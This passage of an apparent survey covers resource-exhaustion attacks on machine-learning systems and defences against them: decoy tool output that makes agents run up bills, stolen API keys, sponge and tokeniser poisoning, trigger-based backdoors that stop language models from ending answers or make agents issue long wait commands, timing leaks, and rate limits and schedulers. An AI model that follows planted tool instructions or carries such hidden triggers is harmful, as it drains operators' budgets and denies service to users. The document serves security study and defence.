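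Operators of some agents also pay for tool use. Anthropic, for instance, charges $10 per 1,000 web searches in addition to token charges, so each extra search an attacker triggers adds one cent to the operator's bill.

Zhou and colleagues report that task success stays high. They count an attack as successful only if the agent took the long route and solved the task. On Llama-3.3-70B, attacks succeeded on 96.2 percent of the ToolBench tasks, compared with an ordinary task success rate of 98.1 percent. The gap was larger for most other models, up to 19 percentage points. An unsuccessful attack can mean that the task failed or that the agent ignored the instructions, and the summary figures don't separate the two.

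The team used an automatic search to improve the attack's wording, but the attack achieves much of its effect without it. A fixed, handwritten version made Llama-3.3-70B write 71,032 tokens on ToolBench, compared with 81,830 for the optimised one. The search mostly made the attack more reliable, raising the success rate on Qwen-3-32B from 51 to 80 percent.

Filters that use a model to judge whether a conversation is unsafe flagged fewer than 3 percent of the attacks, which is unsurprising because a long list of filler isn't harmful content. Limits on tokens or tool calls per session reduced the cost but didn't stop the attacks.

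In the same experiment, the attack also harmed other users by cutting the speed of an ordinary workload on the same machine, which had eight graphics cards, by 35 to 66 percent. The attack filled 35 to 74 percent of the KV cache, which is normally less than 1 percent full. Someone who runs their own model would therefore see slower service, while someone who buys tokens from a large provider would mainly see a higher bill.

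The evidence is weak mainly because the agent was simulated, with prepared tool results and tasks that needed only one tool. A commercial agent might give up on a tool that keeps requesting more, and newer models may be less likely to follow pointless instructions. The attacker also has to get people to install the tool or connect to the server.

### Stolen access is a different problem

The largest documented bills come from theft. In LLMjacking (LLM means large language model), criminals steal a company's keys or login details for paid models, then use the access themselves or sell it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2026) describes cases investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

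*LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and reached $1 million in total at some organisations before anyone revoked the thieves' access. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes one case in which thieves made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or over 17 per second. In another, a resale service shifted almost $1 million in costs to one company while selling unlimited access for about $60 a month. Several victims had never activated the AI services that the thieves used.

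A denial-of-wallet attacker wants to run up the victim's bill, whereas an LLMjacker wants model output to use or sell. The LLMjacker's ordinary requests run up the bill without sponge examples or decoys. Protecting keys stops this theft but does nothing about a decoy in a web page, which works through the victim's own legitimate access.

Theft may dominate the reports because it is profitable, whereas a denial-of-wallet attacker earns nothing directly. In 2021, Kelly and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded denial-of-wallet attack and had to rely on hypothetical motives, such as a company wanting to ruin a young competitor.

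An operator who sees only the number of requests and the charges can't tell whether the attacker wanted the model's answers, because the bill may look similar either way. Shivam (2026), in an article about a report by the security company CrowdStrike, describes LLMjacking and "cost harvesting" as related techniques and mentions a case with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

Theft can also interrupt service, because the thieves use up the victim's quota and the victim's own requests may then fail. The consultancy KPMG describes a team of three developers in Mexico who normally paid $180 a month. Someone with their stolen key ran up over $82,000 in 48 hours, about 38 years' worth of normal bills, and the team faced possible bankruptcy.

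The holder of an API key isn't always the one who pays for its use. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* covers a theft from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Nobody there noticed for weeks. METR regularly uses large numbers of tokens and wasn't paying for them, so there was no natural ceiling on spending and presumably no alarming invoice. An application's users likewise have little reason to notice or care how many tokens an answer took.

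### What is known about energy

Zhou and colleagues measured energy directly, by adding up the power that the graphics cards drew over time. For Llama-3.3-70B on ToolBench, the attack raised energy use from 5.63 to 3,159 watt-hours, a factor of 561. The paper doesn't make clear whether these figures are for one task or for all 261, but the whole set is much more plausible. Eight cards of this type, at their full 700 watts each, would need 34 minutes to use that much energy, which is far too long for a single task on a machine that handles 25 at once. If the figures cover all 261 tasks, the model used about 12 watt-hours per task under attack.

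Many other energy figures are estimates, including those for spiking networks and for the Azure translator. For language models, measurements by Zhou and colleagues suggest that multiplying the number of tokens by a fixed amount of energy per token can give an estimate that is off by a factor of almost two. In the Llama-3.3-70B test, tokens rose by a factor of 315 and energy by a factor of 561. For Mistral Large on BFCL, the other task collection, tokens rose by a factor of 658 and energy by a factor of 535.

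Electricity is also a small part of what a customer pays. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 12 watt-hours cost about an eighth of a cent. The 81,830 output tokens would cost 82 cents at GPT-6.2 Sol's prices and $3.27 at Claude Fable 5.2's. Commercial models may use several times more or less energy per token than Llama-3.3-70B, but electricity would probably still be a small part of the price. An attacker who wants to cause financial harm does it by running up the token bill, and energy use matters mainly to people whose systems run on batteries or have a fixed power supply.

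Measurements on one machine with eight cards don't establish harm at the scale of a data centre. Gu and colleagues point out that most studies measure the extra work at the model, not in the system around it. By a rough calculation, at 12 watt-hours per task, an attacker would need about 83,000 tasks per hour to raise the consumption of a 100-megawatt data centre by 1 percent. At GPT-6.2 Sol's price, the output would cost the attacker about $68,000 an hour. Using stolen keys or planted text would avoid that expense but wouldn't reduce the number of tasks needed.

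Even then, energy use might not rise much. A busy data centre already runs many of its cards near full power, so the attacker's tokens would partly replace other customers' tokens. The electricity bill would stay about the same, and the other customers would wait longer.

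## Limits on work, and what they cost legitimate users

An operator can try to detect and refuse hostile requests, or can limit how much work any request, user or task may cause. The main argument for limits is that they don't depend on guessing anyone's intentions. A server that stops every answer at 4,000 tokens applies the same limit to an attacker's puzzle and a legitimate user's question, so the attacker gains nothing by making the puzzle look natural.

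Attackers can keep improving their disguise to evade detection. The detector that Liu and colleagues tested missed over 98 percent of ReasoningBomb prompts. Attackers can also adapt to input cleaning. In the GateDrain paper, Gu and colleagues tried twelve ways of removing the attacker's changes from a picture, such as compression, added noise and filtering. Heavy JPEG compression worked best, cutting the share of hostile pictures that reached the cloud model to 85.6 percent. Once the attacker took the cleaning into account, the share was at least 99.8 percent for all twelve. The strongest cleaning settings also harmed honest users by lowering the small model's accuracy on ordinary pictures by up to 6.1 percentage points.

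Training on hostile inputs has worked better. In their survey, Gu and colleagues describe an object detector that, under attack, ran at 13 frames per second before such training and 43 after it. Similar training almost eliminated the slowdown in a multi-exit language classifier, but lowered its accuracy by 8 to 18 percentage points. Neither method guarantees a maximum running time.

The main objection to limits is that they harm honest users with hard requests. The olympiad problems that Shi and colleagues replayed had a median output of 17,089 tokens. A limit of 17,000 would cut off more than half of those answers, and an attacker could still use 17,000 tokens per request. Because a reasoning model writes its answer last, a user who hits the limit may wait for 17,000 tokens, get no answer, and try again.

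Gu and colleagues reply that the operator controls how much a limit harms legitimate users by choosing the threshold, whereas a detector's error rate depends on the attacker's effort. They add that a limit does little harm where there is a plausible maximum, such as the number of objects on a road, and much more where there is none, as with reasoning. This seems right for a limit on a single request but is wrong for a limit that many users share, because the attacker can use up the honest users' part.

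### What each limit bounds

| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | How often an account sends requests | Work per request |
| Tokens per minute | How much text an account sends and receives | Memory held by long requests |
| Output limit | Writing passes per answer | Long prompts, number of answers |
| Time-out | Time per request | Work done before the time-out |
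| Reasoning budget | Reasoning tokens per answer | Number of answers |
| Fair scheduling | Each account's share of a busy server | Total load |
| Task budget | Everything an agent spends on a task | Number of tasks |

The limits per account, including fair scheduling, are also weak against someone with many accounts.

A limit on requests is simple, but requests vary widely in size. Sixty requests per minute can mean sixty one-word answers or, with an output limit of 16,384 tokens per request, almost a million tokens. Sheng, Cao and colleagues describe limits on requests per minute as common practice among language-model services in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024). They point out that such limits also waste capacity, because a client that has reached its limit has to wait even when nobody else is using the server.

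Their alternative is a scheduler that keeps a running total for each client:

service received = input weight × input tokens + output weight × output tokens

Output tokens usually have a higher weight than input tokens because the model has to write them one at a time. Whenever the server has room, it admits a request from the waiting client with the lowest total. It updates the totals as the model writes, so it doesn't need to know the length of an answer in advance. When a client joins the queue, the server raises that client's total so that clients can't save up credit while idle. If nobody else is waiting, one client can use the whole server.

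Sheng and colleagues prove that when two clients always have requests waiting, the difference in the service they receive stays within a fixed limit. That limit can be large, because it is at least the number of output tokens that fit in the server's memory, or about 182,000 in the earlier example with Qwen3-8B. The scheduler never interrupts a running request, so an attacker who arrives when the server is quiet could fill its memory before the scheduler can balance service between clients. The scheduler also treats each account as a separate client, so an attacker with 90 accounts competing against 10 honest clients gets 90 percent of the service.

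*Equinox* (2025) argues that token counts alone are not a fair measure of service. In the example from the opening section, fifty requests with prompts and answers of 100 tokens each add up to 10,000 tokens, while one request with a 100-token prompt and a 5,000-token answer adds up to 5,100. A scheduler that counted only tokens would count the long request as about half as much service as the fifty short ones combined, even though it takes up about 17 times as much memory over time (260,000 token-seconds of cache use, against 15,000).

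An output limit prevents a server from running out of cache memory only if the operator also limits prompts and the number of simultaneous requests:

simultaneous requests × (longest prompt + longest answer) ≤ tokens that fit in the cache

In the Qwen3-8B example, the server could safely run only four requests at a time, which most operators would find too wasteful. One alternative in the survey by Gu and colleagues is to estimate each request's length and send it to a group of servers of suitable size. The method's developers say that preparing every server for the longest requests cuts the number of requests each can handle at once by a factor of 4 to 8.

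Time-outs, like the cut-off Shumailov and colleagues proposed, limit delay directly. But the user may lose a nearly finished answer, and the server's work on it is wasted. On a busy shared server, a time-out can also end a legitimate request that is late only because of other people's requests.

For an agent, the limit has to cover the whole task, because the attack by Zhou and colleagues got around limits on single answers. In the earlier price example, a budget of 20 cents per task would limit an attacked task to 10 times the ordinary cost, down from about 200 times. But it would also stop a legitimate task that needs 30 cents, perhaps one step before the end. If the agent hands work to other agents, they all have to draw on the same budget.

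Default settings provide only some of these protections. vLLM's defaults don't ensure fairness between customers, so operators have to add it. Anthropic's subscriptions have weekly allowances, which limit total use but still let a subscriber send many computationally heavy requests in a short time. Ultralytics, a popular object detection package, keeps at most 300 boxes per image by default. It also has a time limit, after which it skips the remaining images in a batch.

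### Enforced limits and encouragement to be brief

A limit is hard if the server stops the model once it reaches that limit. Many methods for shortening reasoning only make long answers less likely. Gu and colleagues describe Concise CoT, which tells the model to reason briefly. It shortened answers by about 48 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy outside mathematics. CoT-Valve instead adjusts the model's parameters. It cut the average reasoning length on school-level mathematics problems from 741 to 225 tokens and lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 percent.

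These averages come from ordinary questions, so they don't show how long an answer can get under attack. The model may ignore an instruction to be brief, and an attacker may be able to remove or contradict it. Training the model to be brief is harder to undo from outside, but it doesn't set a maximum length either. Conformal Thinking stops the reasoning when a statistical rule indicates that further reasoning is unlikely to help. Its guarantee depends on assumptions that an attacker's puzzles might violate.

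Encouraging brevity can still make a hard limit less harmful, because if answers to legitimate users get shorter, the operator can lower the limit without cutting off more of them. For example, if the longest of these answers shrink from 20,000 tokens to 10,000, the operator can lower the limit from 20,000 to 10,000 without cutting any of them off, which halves the most output an attacker can get from one request. The benefit would be smaller if the hardest questions still needed long answers, because the longest answers determine how far the operator can lower the limit.

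### Limiting what enters a stage or what leaves it

An output cap limits the results leaving a stage, while an admission cap limits the work entering it. In text generation, an output cap also limits the work, because each token takes one pass through the model. It doesn't limit the work of reading the prompt, which needs its own limit.

In object detection, the two caps can have very different effects. If 20,000 candidate boxes reach non-maximum suppression and none overlap, checking every pair takes about 200 million comparisons. An output cap applied afterwards, as in the EVADE tests, does not reduce that number.

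The program could instead stop once it has kept 300 boxes, which would take about 6 million comparisons. According to Gu and colleagues, Ultralytics's suppression code doesn't stop early. An admission cap of the 1,000 most confident candidates would reduce the work to 499,500 comparisons. Gu and colleagues found no study that measured suppression time under attack with different admission caps.

A cap of either kind keeps the most confident boxes, and attackers try to make their phantom boxes confident, so a cap can keep the system fast while discarding the boxes around real cars. The survey reports a defence against TrackFlood that caps the boxes passed from the detector to the tracker, both overall and for each region of the image. This defence brought the total time to within 3 percent of normal. Getting within 1 percent for the detector RT-DETR required a cap so tight that it discarded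 58 percent of the boxes in ordinary scenes, with no attack under way.

### TrackShield

SlowTrack fills a tracker's memory with phantom tracks, so a cap on boxes per frame isn't enough. TrackShield, by Gu and colleagues, limits both the tracks and the boxes that the tracker compares. The tracker ByteTrack matches them in three rounds in each frame, and TrackShield has separate caps for each round. The team set the caps slightly above what 99 percent of ordinary frames needed. In the main test, they allowed at most

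24 × 20 + 4 × 19 + 2 × 4 = 564 comparisons per frame

Without the caps, 1,678 tracks and 500 boxes could require about 839,000 comparisons in a single round.

TrackShield also monitors counts such as the number of tracks and the share that find a match. If these look unusual, it limits new tracks to 15 per frame. If they look unusual in at least three of the last five frames, it also deletes tracks that are new or poorly supported. The caps on comparisons apply even when these counts look normal.

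| Jetson AGX Orin | Mean tracking time | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 3.27 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 139.90 ms | 100% |
| Attack, monitor's responses only | 44.18 ms | 100% |
| Attack, comparison caps only | 12.62 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full TrackShield | 6.27 ms | 0.7% |

The caps alone made tracking 11 times as fast as it was under attack with no defense, but most frames were still late because the pipeline normally has only about 11 milliseconds to spare. Deleting tracks saved the few extra milliseconds needed to meet the deadline.

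Without an attack, TrackShield added about 1 millisecond per frame and lowered the standard tracking score from 57.57 to 56.51. But at the monitor's most sensitive setting, the score fell to 17.43 because the monitor flagged almost every ordinary frame as suspicious.

Under attack, TrackShield removed almost all the phantoms, but the tracker missed 12,047 of 12,075 real objects, compared with 8,263 without the defence. While the monitor detects a lasting attack, the program deletes every new track, real or false. In a separate test that spared new tracks, over 95 percent of real objects still went undetected, so the deletions can't account for all the misses.

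Gu and colleagues argue that a timely but degraded result at least gives the rest of the car's software a chance to react. That's true only if the software can detect that the result is degraded, since an almost empty list of objects could also mean an empty road. The monitor could provide a warning, but it responded on about 95 percent of attacked frames and 5 percent of ordinary ones, so a car that braked for every response would brake far too often.

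In one crowded video, the attack raised the average number of tracks only from 41.5 to 50.2. TrackShield cut the average to 4, so the defence probably did more damage here than the attack.

All the attacks in these tests targeted the undefended system, and nobody has tested TrackShield against an attacker who adapts to it. Such an attacker couldn't exceed the caps on comparisons but could try to fool the monitor or overload a step outside the caps. In a test with another tracker, BoT-SORT, the defence reduced tracking time under attack from 26.65 to 10.94 seconds, still far above the normal time of about 0.11 seconds. Nearly all the remaining time went into comparing the appearance of objects, which happens before the caps apply and is therefore a likely target.

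### PD3F

*PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines limits with an estimate of how suspicious each user is. It scores each finished request by comparing its running time, graphics processor use, and input and output length with those of ordinary requests. It keeps a reputation for each user and serves users with the best reputations first. Unusual requests that take a lot of computation lower a user's reputation, which recovers gradually while the user waits.

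Reputation also determines how long an answer may get before the system tries to end it:

soft limit = minimum + (reputation ÷ starting reputation) × (maximum − minimum)

The minimum soft limit is twice the average length of an ordinary answer. If that average is 300 tokens and the maximum is 4,096, a user with half the starting reputation gets a soft limit of 2,348 tokens. Beyond the soft limit, the system makes the end-of-sequence token more likely, but it forces the model to stop only at the maximum.

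Under attack, PD3F increased the rate at which ordinary requests were completed by up to 500 percent compared with serving requests in order of arrival. In one test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, processing all requests took 18,758 seconds with the soft limit and 67,943 seconds without it.

The improvement would probably be smaller on a modern server. The tests ran on local machines that handled one request at a time, so each hostile request blocked everyone behind it. Continuous batching already removes much of that delay. Zhang and colleagues also tested PD3F against known attacks, not against an attacker who knew about it. New users start with a full reputation, and PD3F scores a request only after it has finished, so someone who kept opening accounts could get one long answer from each before the penalty applied.

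The evidence on how PD3F affects honest users is mixed. Without an attack, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed 0.63 requests per minute when it served them in order of arrival and 0.38 with PD3F, so the same 50 requests took 67 percent longer. Four of the other five models were faster with PD3F. Changing the order of requests shouldn't change the total time when a server handles them one by one, so some of these differences may come from random variation in answer length.

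To check whether the answers got worse, the team used 100 questions from each of three standard test sets. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by 4 or 5 points on all three models, while scores on school mathematics stayed the same or rose. With so few questions, changes of a few points could easily be due to chance. The questions also usually need only short answers, so the check provides little evidence about honest users who need long ones, who are the most likely to suffer.

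### Bounded Escalation

Bounded Escalation protects the cloud model in the GateDrain system. Each client has an allowance of five cloud requests, which refills at 0.69 per second. Logged-in clients go first, and the others may fill at most half of the 64 places in the queue. An optional cap admits about 15 requests per second from all clients who haven't logged in, combined. If the cloud refuses a picture, the user gets the small model's answer.

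Gu and colleagues simulated an attacker who spread 25 cloud requests per second over 250 identities, none of them logged in. The table gives P99 latency for honest users' requests that the cloud accepted, and the share of requests it refused from honest users who hadn't logged in.

| Defence | P99, logged in | P99, all honest users | Refused, not logged in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
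| Logged-in clients go first | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| Bounded Escalation without overall cap | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| Bounded Escalation with overall cap | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

Logged-in clients are well protected in all three defended cases. Only the overall cap helps other clients, and it does so by refusing more than half of their requests, so the benefit goes only to those whose requests are accepted.

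The 13 honest clients who hadn't logged in together sent about 6 cloud requests per second, and the attacker sent 25. The cap admitted about 15 of these 31 requests regardless of who sent them, so it refused about 52 percent of each group's requests. If the attacker doubled the flood to 50 per second and the operator left the cap unchanged, it would refuse about 73 percent of each group's requests.

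Gu and colleagues estimate that average accuracy for all honest users fell from 89.7 to 85.5 percent. Nearly all the extra refusals went to clients who hadn't logged in. They made up 13 of the 25 honest clients, so their accuracy would have fallen by about 8 percentage points.

A looser cap refuses fewer requests but brings back the delay. At 32 requests per second, the refusal rate was only 3 percent, but P99 latency for all honest users rose to about 1.5 seconds. At the tighter setting, a plain overall cap without the other rules did nearly as well as the full system, with a P99 of 94 milliseconds in a shorter run. The other rules matter when the cap is loose. At 32 requests per second, they kept P99 for logged-in clients at 76 milliseconds, compared with 1,623 milliseconds for the plain cap.

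Unlike PD3F and TrackShield, Bounded Escalation was tested against attackers who adapted to it, in simulation. They used up to 2,500 identities, kept each just below its allowance, or sent requests in bursts. P99 latency for logged-in clients stayed below 90 milliseconds. But the attackers changed how they sent requests without also adjusting their pictures, and the study excluded attackers with stolen logins.

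### Limits that don't add up

Limiting how long each part of a system can run doesn't guarantee that the whole system will meet its deadline. Suppose a car's software processes each frame in five stages, which normally take 15 milliseconds each and are limited to 25. If the deadline is 100 milliseconds, an attacker can make the frame late by pushing every stage to its limit, for a total of 125. Lowering each limit to 20 would prevent this, but it would also cut off legitimate frames that need 25 milliseconds in one stage and would still finish on time. A shared limit of 100 milliseconds would allow those frames, provided the software can decide what to drop when time runs out.

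No study has tested a defence across a whole system against an attacker who adapts to it. In their survey, Gu and colleagues looked for a defence that researchers had tested on at least two kinds of stage together, measuring both the resources used and the final outcome, such as collisions or completed requests. They found none, even without requiring an adaptive attacker. The closest evidence came from Li and colleagues, whose buffers restored much of a traffic system's speed by discarding most of its detections.

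## Cases on the border between the three goals

An attacker who alters a neural network before anyone uses it can slow it down without sending it a request. Changing the model without its owner's permission breaches integrity, but users notice a slow service. The goals also overlap when a model's running time reveals secrets, or when a service becomes useless while doing less work than usual. In such cases, an attacker can breach one goal to undermine another.

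### Altering a model so that it uses more energy

Training a large network takes a lot of computation, so some companies pay a contractor to do it. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, by Cinà and colleagues, examines what a dishonest contractor could do. The customer supplies the training data and later checks that the model is accurate enough. The contractor delivers an accurate model whose neurons output very few zeros, so a chip that skips multiplications by zero saves hardly any energy on any input.

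Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters to make its error as small as possible. In sponge poisoning, the contractor minimises a different quantity:

error on all training examples − λ × estimated number of non-zero activations on a small share of them

The factor λ sets how much energy use counts compared with accuracy. In the estimate, each activation *a* contributes

*a*² ÷ (*a*² + σ)

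where σ is a very small number such as 0.0001. The result is 0 for a zero and almost 1 for any activation clearly different from zero, so large activations no longer count for more, as they did with the norm in the original sponge paper.

Cinà and colleagues tested two image classifiers on three collections of pictures, using the simulated chip from the sponge paper. With the stronger settings of λ, energy use rose by factors of 1.22 to 1.57. Accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points, and on a collection of celebrity faces it rose slightly. The factor of 1.57 is close to the maximum of 1.59 for this kind of attack on that network, which already used 62.7 percent of the energy it would need if the chip skipped nothing.

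A customer could measure the model's energy use before accepting it, but would have trouble judging the result, because the share of energy that the six untampered models needed ranged from 63 to 77 percent, and a customer with only the tampered model doesn't know what is normal for it. Retraining with the sign of λ reversed lowers energy use again, but requires some of the computation that the customer wanted to avoid.

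The attack was harder to hide when other researchers tried it. When te Lintelo and colleagues ran the published code, one classifier's accuracy on traffic signs fell from 88 to 74 percent, which most customers would notice. In a 2023 study, Wang and colleagues found that sponge poisoning increased energy use on phones, and that newer processors with built-in accelerators may be more vulnerable than older ones.

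SkipSponge, te Lintelo and colleagues' own attack, needs no training. It changes biases, the constants that a network adds to its intermediate sums. A higher bias makes more of these sums positive, so ReLU turns fewer of them into zeros. The attacker raises one bias a little, checks that energy use has gone up and accuracy hasn't fallen too far, and repeats until a check fails. Then the attacker moves on to the next bias. About 1 percent of the training data is enough for the checks.

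The attack raised energy use on the simulated chip by 1.4 to 13.1 percent. The attackers accepted a loss of up to five percentage points of accuracy, and seven of the eight image classifiers lost the full five. The attack gained least on a ResNet-18 network, which used 1.4 percent more energy while its accuracy fell from 57 to 52 percent. The extra mistakes would matter far more to that network's users than the extra energy, so the main harm there is to integrity, even though the attacker was targeting availability.

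An attacker can also alter a model after its owner has installed it. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that repeatedly accesses parts of a memory chip until neighbouring bits change. Changing 31 bits slowed an object detector by up to 71.6 milliseconds. They also describe an attack that keeps a language model from ending its answers by changing only one to four bits.

In all these attacks, "integrity" can mean that the model is the one its owner approved or that its answers are correct. At its most effective, sponge poisoning changes the model but leaves its answers correct, so testing the answers doesn't reveal the tampering. Changing the model still counts as a breach of integrity under the US Code's wording about improper modification.

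### Teaching a language model not to stop

Language models usually don't give a very long answer when asked for one. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) sent 125 such requests to each of seven models, and the average answer stayed under 2,000 tokens. They suspected that the models had learned to keep answers short from the short example answers used in fine-tuning, the last stage of training. If so, fine-tuning on one very long example might remove this limit.

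Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's public service for less than a dollar, using nine ordinary examples and one with a repetitive answer that ran to the model's limit of 16,384 tokens. When asked to repeat various phrases, the poisoned model wrote 16,384 tokens every time, while a copy fine-tuned on ten ordinary examples averaged 489. On ordinary questions, the poisoned model's scores stayed the same and its answers stayed roughly the same length. Poisoning with a long article or a long program instead of a repetitive text didn't produce long answers.

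Someone who controls the whole training process can hide the behaviour behind a trigger, a phrase that an ordinary user is unlikely to type. Gao and colleagues trained a model to give the end-of-sequence token a low probability at every position whenever the trigger is present. Their attack changes the model's parameters to get the effect that Engorgio gets by changing the prompt. With 1 percent of the training examples poisoned, a Llama 2 model wrote 133 tokens on average in answer to ordinary questions, and 16,384 when the same questions contained the trigger.

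In the GPT-4o experiment, it is less clear whose integrity the attacker has breached. Customers are allowed to fine-tune their own copies, so an attacker who does so hasn't modified anything that belongs to someone else. The attacker deceives people later, by offering them the copy as an ordinary assistant. The US Code's definition of integrity includes authenticity, so this still counts as a breach of integrity, though less clearly than the dishonest contractor's case.

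The same team also poisoned agents. One agent responded to the trigger with a command that makes the computer wait for about 28 hours. Writing that command takes only a few tokens and waiting takes almost no energy, so the attack makes the agent unavailable without increasing its work. A time-out would help against this attack, but an output limit wouldn't.

### The same text in twice as many tokens

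A tokeniser splits any text into tokens in one standard way, but other sequences of tokens can spell the same text. The word "timing" might normally be one token, but a model could also write it as "tim" and "ing", or as six single letters. Models rarely use these other splits because they have learned from text split in the standard way. In *FragToken*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to use them all the time. The attacker is again a contractor who fine-tunes a model for a company.

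Splitting everything into the smallest possible pieces made a Llama 3.1 model write 4.11 times as many tokens, but its average accuracy on three test sets fell from 82 to 72 percent. FragToken splits each answer only part of the way and keeps common word fragments together. It trains the model on its own earlier answers, so only the way the text is split into tokens is new. With FragToken, the same model wrote 2.46 times as many tokens and scored 80 percent. Across four models, the average factor ranged from 1.99 to 2.46. Accuracy fell more in mathematics, by 3 to 6 percentage points on every model.

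In a test with 50 ordinary questions, the Llama model wrote 2.56 times as many tokens and took 2.44 times as long. The attacker needn't send any requests, because every ordinary request now takes more work. If the factor of 2.44 held for all traffic, any server that had been more than 41 percent busy could no longer keep up. A model that slows down only when a request contains a trigger does more damage per hostile request, but less overall if such requests are rare. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, one of the triggered attacks by Gao and colleagues multiplied the average time by 9.51 when every request contained the trigger, and by 1.88 when one in ten did.

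An operator who knew about the FragToken attack could probably detect it with almost no computation, although the FragToken paper presents it as hard to detect. Five automatic checks for strange prompts and repetitive answers flagged 18 percent of the attack's cases in total, compared with 22 percent for the untampered model, but none of these checks counts tokens. An operator could run each finished answer through the tokeniser again and divide the number of tokens the model wrote by the standard number. This ratio is about 1 for an untampered model, and the lowest average in the paper's results for FragToken is 1.47.

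FragToken separates the two kinds of integrity even more clearly than sponge poisoning does. The model isn't the one the company ordered, but its text looks normal to a reader. Whether availability suffers depends on how much spare capacity the servers have. If they have plenty, users hardly notice, and the damage is financial. A company that charges by the token would pass that cost on to its customers.

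### Running time that reveals private information

The variable running time that makes energy-latency attacks possible can also leak information. A language model takes roughly the same time for every token it writes, so anyone who can time an answer can estimate its length. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) studies an attacker who can't read a user's encrypted internet traffic but can see how large the messages are and how long each answer takes.

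An attacker who knows the size of a translation and how long it took to generate can guess its language, because tokenisers split text in some languages into more pieces than others. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens per second and two users each receive a translation of 300 bytes. If the first translation takes 3 seconds, it has about 150 tokens of 2 bytes each. If the second takes 1.2 seconds, it has about 60 tokens of 5 bytes each, so it is probably in a different language. The attacker learns the typical number of bytes per token for each language beforehand by requesting translations from the same service.

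This attack used response times to identify the language with an average precision of 76 to 83 percent on three translation models that supported 10 to 13 of the tested languages. It can combine up to 50 requests from the same user, and a single request would presumably reveal less.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked GPT-4o remotely, on OpenAI's servers. The model classified texts and explained its decisions, and its explanations tended to be longer for some classes than for others. The attacker used this difference to identify the class correctly 74.7 percent of the time. Guessing would be right half the time on a task with two equally common classes, so the leak is modest. The attacker also has to know what task the model is doing.

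Time to first token can also reveal what other people have typed. Many servers keep the KV cache of earlier prompts, and when a new prompt begins the same way, the server reuses the stored results and answers sooner. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) explains that a fast answer indicates a match. An attacker can send guesses, such as a person's name followed by different details, and see which ones get fast answers. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports that hidden information was recoverable in up to 52.5 percent of the prompts that contained secrets.

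The attacker may not even need to use the service. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a program that runs on another graphics processor in the same server and times its own operations. An attacker could use these times to infer the length of a language model's answers and whether the model had refused a request. The attack worked on a model that kept part of its data in the server's ordinary memory, which the attacker's program also used.

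These attacks breach confidentiality alone, because the attacker only watches and nobody has to wait longer. Defending against them, however, can reduce availability. An operator could make the model write 4,096 tokens for every request and throw away the surplus. Timing would then reveal nothing, but an answer of 400 tokens would take about ten times as many writing passes, which is the same effect as an energy-latency attack. Holding back a finished answer until a fixed time has passed avoids the extra computation, but users have to wait. Giving each customer a separate cache prevents leaks between customers, but loses some of the shared cache's speed.

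A limit on the work done per request can also leak a little information. Gu and colleagues point out that an observer may be able to tell when a request has reached the limit.

### Denial with less work than usual

A robot that receives the order "pick up the carrot" and doesn't move is unavailable to its user, although its computer may be doing less work than usual. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) produced this failure in vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and generate tokens that control a robot. The attack changes the image slightly so that the model immediately generates the end-of-sequence token that normally ends a series of movements or, in other models, a token that means "do nothing". This is the opposite of attacks on output length, which are designed to delay the end-of-sequence token.

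The attacker knows the model's parameters but not the instruction, so the image has to work for any instruction. Wang and colleagues alternated between rewording a set of instructions to make the robot as hard to freeze as possible and adjusting the image to freeze it anyway. With brightness changes of at most 4 out of 255 levels, the attack succeeded in 60, 73 and 95 percent of cases on three models, an average of 76.2 percent. Most of the effect came from using many varied instructions, while the rewording step added 2 to 3 percentage points on two of the models and about 11 on the third.

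All the tests used images from a collection of simulated robot tasks. The researchers argue that freezing is easier to maintain than other attacks, because a motionless robot's camera stays in the same place and the altered image still fits the view. But the attacker would still need a way to alter what the camera records, and people or objects moving in front of the robot would change the scene.

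Gu and colleagues describe a similar attack through a robot's microphone. Short phrases that sounded like safety warnings made the robot stop in up to 98.3 percent of cases. The robot arguably did what it should by stopping in response to a warning, although the warning was false.

Text services can fail in the same way. If a company's chatbot looks up answers in a shared collection of documents, an attacker could add a document that makes the model reply that it has no reliable information. An attacker could also add a phrase to other people's prompts that makes a safety filter reject them. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) lists attacks through safeguards as one of three main kinds of denial of service against language models.

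A refusal of 20 tokens takes far less computation than an answer of 400, so if an attack makes a model refuse requests, a monitor that tracks only load and response time would show an unusually fast, healthy service. Limits on computation don't help either, because the attack stays far below them.

In these cases, wrong outputs from the model or filter breach integrity and cause a loss of availability. This loss is the older, error-based kind that security researchers described in 2006. One wrongful refusal is a mistake, but a system that refuses almost every legitimate request gives its users no service. No natural threshold separates mistakes from unavailability, so it's more informative to report the share of legitimate requests that receive a useful answer.

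Gu and colleagues call freezing and halting attacks "availability-adjacent" and exclude them from their main classification because the amount of computation doesn't rise. That is reasonable in a survey of latency attacks. But under NIST's definition, which doesn't require extra computation, a robot that ignores its authorised user is a clear case of denial of service.

### A correct answer that stops too soon

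When a limit cuts off an answer, the part the recipient gets may still be correct. Gu and colleagues count truncated answers among the integrity and fairness failures that a limit can cause. Truncation could also be called an availability failure, because the service didn't provide the rest of the answer. The better description seems to depend mainly on whether the recipient can tell that something is missing.

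| What arrives | Can the recipient tell? | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
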